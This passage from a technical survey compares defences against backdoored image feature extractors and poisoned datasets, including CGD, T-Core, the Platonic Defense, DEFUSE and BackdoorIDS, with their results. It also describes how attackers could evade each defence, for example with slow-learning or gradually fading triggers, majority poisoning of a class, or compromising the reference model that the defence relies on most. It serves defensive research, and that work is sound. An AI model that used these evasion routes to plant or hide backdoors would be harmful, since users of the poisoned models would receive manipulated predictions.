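CLIP's backdoor did not transfer in any of these cases. If the trigger is absent from the suspect dataset, it never affects CLIP's predictions there, so the new classifier cannot learn the backdoor from them. If the trigger is the same but the target classes differ, CLIP classifies the stamped trucks as, for example, "frog" while their labels are "deer". This mismatch gives the trucks high CLIP scores, as they would have with a clean CLIP.

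The last row is the closest to the case of a single attacker who controls both the extractor and the dataset. CLIP classifies the stamped trucks as deer, so their CLIP scores are low. Their model scores are still very low because a patch is easy to learn. The bottom 10% of model scores covers 5,000 images, enough to include all 2,500 that the attacker poisoned.

An attacker who supplies both files would do better to choose a trigger that the suspect classifier learns slowly. BPP might work, since CGD failed against it on SVHN, where CLIP gave no useful information. A backdoored CLIP would be worse than a useless one, because it would support the false labels, and the third loss would then train the classifier to respond to the trigger. These tests are good evidence that CGD withstands a simple patch in both places, but not that it withstands a pair designed to defeat it.

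A defender can reduce this risk by using CLIP only to select the clean set and giving that set to another defence. On CIFAR-10, the best such combination left an average attack success rate of 7.3% and a clean accuracy of 86.4%, so avoiding CLIP's guidance makes the defence considerably worse.

### Growing a trusted core

Some users have to include the extractor in the final model because they lack the computing power to train another one. Zhang and colleagues designed their defence, T-Core, for this situation. They assume that the extractor, the dataset or both may be poisoned.

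An experiment on GTSRB showed why cleaning only the extractor or only the dataset is not enough. The BadEncoder attack put a trigger in the extractor, and the dataset was poisoned with the same trigger. Without a defence, the trigger worked on 99.97% of images. Anti-backdoor learning then isolated 3,920 images for the model to unlearn, including apparently all but one of the poisoned images (519). The trigger still worked on 95.86% of images afterwards, and clean accuracy fell from 78.10% to 30.14%.

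T-Core looks for elements that are very likely to be clean and builds outward from them:

1. **Seed images.** Train a head on the suspect data and record every image's features at several layers. In each class, keep the images that belong to the largest cluster at every layer. Among these, select the ones whose nearest neighbours of the same class stay the same from layer to layer, up to 1% of the class.
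2. **A larger clean set.** Train the head on the suspect data and, at the same time, on the seed images with random wrong labels. This destroys what the head knows about ordinary images, but the link between trigger and label survives. The images with the highest loss are therefore likely to be clean. Add them to the seeds and repeat until the set holds 10% of the data.
3. **Trusted channels.** A channel is one of the filters in a layer of the extractor. Adjust the normalisation layers, which rescale the features, until the model does badly on the suspect data. Then learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel so that the model recovers on the clean set. Trust the channels with the highest weights, normally 90% of them, and reset the others to random values.
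4. **The final model.** Train the head and the reset channels on the clean set, and keep adding images that the model already fits well. Towards the end, add those whose loss falls least when a copy of the model trains on the remaining images, since triggered images tend to be learned quickly. Stop at 90% of the dataset.

The seed images were the most thoroughly tested part of T-Core. Zhang and colleagues ran 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned, and every seed image was clean in 212 of them. Most datasets had few errors, but SVHN had more because its photographs often contain stray digits. Zhang and colleagues also report that none of 14 existing defences matched T-Core, either overall or at any single stage.

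T-Core needs no reference extractor or verified images, but it assumes that poisoned images are a minority in every class. That assumption would fail if an attacker poisoned most of a small class. The last step admits nine-tenths of the dataset, so if more than a tenth is poisoned, some poisoned images must be admitted. Even if less is poisoned, the ranking has to be very good, because a few dozen remaining poisoned images can install a backdoor.

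A defender can repair an extractor by resetting channels or by fine-tuning it. Perturb and Recover (PAR, 2026) fine-tunes a suspect CLIP model to move its features away from their original values, while further training on image-text pairs preserves its accuracy. Any repair is hard to confirm, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. Fine-tuning may leave the trigger partly working or activate a dormant backdoor, so a repaired extractor needs the same precautions as an unrepaired one.

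### Disagreement between extractors

A defender can also keep the suspect extractor and compare its output on each image with that of other extractors. Chen and colleagues base the Platonic Defense on the observation that large extractors tend to represent the same images as similar, even when trained on different data with different methods. If several extractors place a photograph among trucks and the suspect one places it among deer, the photograph may contain a trigger.

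Different extractors produce vectors of different lengths, so one cannot compare them directly. The Platonic Defense trains a network that converts them into comparable vectors, h_s for the suspect extractor and h_1 to h_K for the K references. It then computes an energy:

E = −(α × average of cos(h_s, h_k) over the references + β)

Training sets the constants α (always positive) and β. High energy means disagreement. For example, with α = 10 and β = −5, an average similarity of 0.8 gives an energy of −3, and an average similarity of 0.1 gives 4.

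The network learns only from clean ImageNet photographs, without their labels. Training lowers the energy of matched examples, in which all the vectors come from the same photograph, and raises the energy of mismatched ones, in which some vectors come from a different photograph.

Chen and colleagues prove that the average energies of the two groups must differ if the extractors share information. Let S be the suspect extractor's features and R the references' features. The ideal energy is −log p(S | R), plus a term that depends only on R and cancels in the comparison. Its averages are:

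- matched: H(S | R), the uncertainty about S that remains when R is known
- mismatched: H(S) + D, where H(S) is the total uncertainty about S and D is the extra error from predicting S with an unrelated R

Since D is never negative, the gap between them is

H(S) + D − H(S | R) = I(S; R) + D ≥ I(S; R)

Here I(S; R) is the mutual information, which measures how much R reveals about S. The more the extractors have in common, the larger the guaranteed gap. If the trained network has a gap γ and the energies vary around their averages by no more than a Gaussian with standard deviation κ would, then

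AUROC ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−γ² / 8κ²)

A gap of 6κ guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.978. Below about 2.4κ, the formula guarantees nothing.

The proof is about features from unrelated images, but an attacker chooses which features triggered images get. Giving a truck image the features of a deer is much like a random mismatch, but giving a dog image the features of a cat is a milder mismatch that the bound does not cover. The experiments are better evidence on this point. Chen and colleagues planted seven kinds of backdoor in a self-supervised vision transformer and used DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 as references. The AUROC for detecting triggered images ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and averaged 0.94.

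A second version of the defence corrects features instead of flagging images. It learns to restore clean features altered by random noise, guided by the references. Across the same seven attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Noisy Alignment was the hardest to correct and still succeeded on about 18% of triggered images.

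The corrected features depend heavily on the references, so a defender who trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 enough to use them as references could often replace the suspect extractor with one of them. The Platonic Defense makes more sense if the suspect extractor is much better at a specialised task, or if replacing it would mean rebuilding a system that depends on it.

### Drawing the image again

Tuo Chen, who led the work on the Platonic Defense, also led *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which looks for disagreement in a different way. DEFUSE gives the suspect extractor's features to SDXL, a public image generator, which draws a new picture from them. If a trigger has given a photograph of a truck the features of a banana, the generator should draw a banana.

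The defender first fine-tunes part of the generator so that it accepts the extractor's features in place of a text description. A reference extractor φ, normally DINOv2, then compares the original image x with the new picture x′:

score = cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

A low similarity score suggests a trigger. Comparing features works better than comparing pixels because the new picture shows the same kind of object as the original, but rarely in the same position. On a CLIP model backdoored through poisoned captions, DINOv2 feature similarity had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.735 for pixel distance.

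DEFUSE's AUPRC was between 0.81 and 0.96 across seven attacks. About half the test images seem to have had a trigger, so guessing would score about 0.5. In a more realistic test, where only 1% of the images were poisoned and the defender could remove at most 10% of the data, DEFUSE was effective only against the caption attack of Carlini and Terzis.

The generator does not need perfectly clean training images. Detection was barely worse when 30,000 of the images used to fine-tune it, about 3.3%, were poisoned. An attacker who knew the whole procedure did more damage by making small changes to each test image, which lowered the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images raised it to 0.90.

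The reference extractor, DINOv2, is a more serious weakness. If it had the same backdoor as the suspect extractor, it would produce banana features for both the stamped truck and the generator's picture of a banana. The two would match, and DEFUSE would accept the stamped image.

### A test without a reference

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the developers of DBD) avoids this dependence by using only the suspect extractor and the image under test. It relies on the trigger dominating the features. As the detector covers more of a truck image stamped with a trigger, the features should change very little until the trigger disappears, then jump towards those of a truck. The features of an ordinary photograph should change gradually.

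BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order until three-quarters are hidden. It extracts features at every stage of this masking and groups them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links points lying within a chosen radius of each other. The radius is the average cosine distance among the first five feature vectors, multiplied by 5 for small ResNets or 50 for large models such as CLIP. If the method finds more than one group, it treats this as a sign of a trigger.

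Suppose the first five vectors of a triggered image are 0.001 apart. With a multiplier of 50, the radius is 0.05, so a later jump of 0.4 splits the sequence in two. If the first five vectors of a clean image are 0.01 apart, the radius is 0.5, so the same jump does not split the sequence.

The table gives results for four backdoored extractors. DRUPE is a variant of BadEncoder that makes triggered images harder to distinguish by their features, and BadCLIP attacks CLIP with an optimised patch. Clean accuracy counts every flagged clean image as an error.

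| Attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4% | 46.9% |

BackdoorIDS also flagged 97% of images with a faint trigger spread over the whole picture, so it is not limited to patches. But its false alarms are a problem, because few deployed systems could refuse to answer for a quarter of ordinary images. In these tests, 5% of the images had a trigger, so only about one in six of the alarms for the transformer was real. Raising the multiplier or using more than five initial vectors reduces false alarms, but the method then misses somewhat more triggered images.

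False alarms matter less when cleaning a training set, since they only remove some usable images. Checking 50,000 images with a CLIP transformer would take just under three hours at the reported speed of 0.2 seconds per image. The detector flags images that activate a backdoor in the extractor, so it could complement a label audit when one supplier provided both the extractor and the training set. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. An attacker who controls the extractor might also train the trigger to lose its effect gradually, which would remove the jump the detector relies on.

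### Who checks the references

Most of these defences test one extractor by trusting another. CGD relies on CLIP, the Platonic Defense on its references, and DEFUSE on both DINOv2 and a generator. Agreement with DINOv2 does not prove that an extractor is clean if nobody can show that DINOv2 is clean, and a defender who could show that would have less need to check other extractors.

This objection is a strong argument against any claim of certification, but the tests don't need a perfectly clean reference. As with the backdoored versions of CLIP, a backdoor in the reference would do little harm if its trigger or target class differed from the suspect extractor's. The reference fails only if it responds to the same trigger in much the same way as the suspect extractor.

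Using several reference models makes it less likely that all of them contain the same backdoor as the suspect extractor. Suppose each of three references has a 1% chance of containing it. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three contain it is one in a million. But if half of each model's risk comes from a web source that all three were trained on, that chance rises to about 0.5%, and adding more references trained on the same source will not reduce it.

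The defence must also use its references well. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who had compromised some of the four references (DINOv2, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 and Qwen2-VL) in a larger version of the Platonic Defense.

| Compromised references | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 70.3% |
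| DINOv2, AIMv2 and Qwen2-VL | 3.9% |
| All four | 100.0% |

Compromising SigLIP 2 alone did more damage than compromising the other three together. The trained network had apparently learned to rely mainly on SigLIP 2, so using four references gave much less protection than one might expect. A defender could instead train a separate comparison for each reference and flag an image if any comparison shows a mismatch. An attacker would then have to fool every reference, but the defender would get more false alarms.

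Independence is most plausible when the threat is a tampered file. An attacker who uploads an altered copy of CLIP to a sharing site cannot also change the files that Meta and Google distribute. Comparing the copy with DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 is then a strong test, if the defender gets both from their makers. A dishonest maker is similarly limited, because it does not control its competitors' models.

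Comparing extractors may miss a trigger that comes from poisoned web pages, because several makers may collect the same pages. DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2 all learned from web images, and some makers used one model to choose the training data for another. The risk is realistic, since the birthday cake trigger turned up in models trained on two different web collections. If the suspect extractor and all the references have learned the same trigger, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the comparison will not reveal the trigger.

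Two extractors trained on overlapping images can still be partly independent if their training methods differ. A false caption can teach CLIP to associate a white square with deer, but it cannot affect DINOv2, which learns without captions. The difference helps less if the attacker put the square mainly on photographs of deer, because self-supervised training can then link the two without text.

To guard against poisoned web data that the extractors share, at least one reference should be trained on old, curated data, such as the original ImageNet files. It would probably be weaker than DINOv2 and have less in common with the suspect extractor, so the mutual-information bound would guarantee a smaller gap. But it would be much less likely to share a trigger that someone placed on the web years later, and CGD's results with a noisy CLIP suggest that even a weak second model can be useful.
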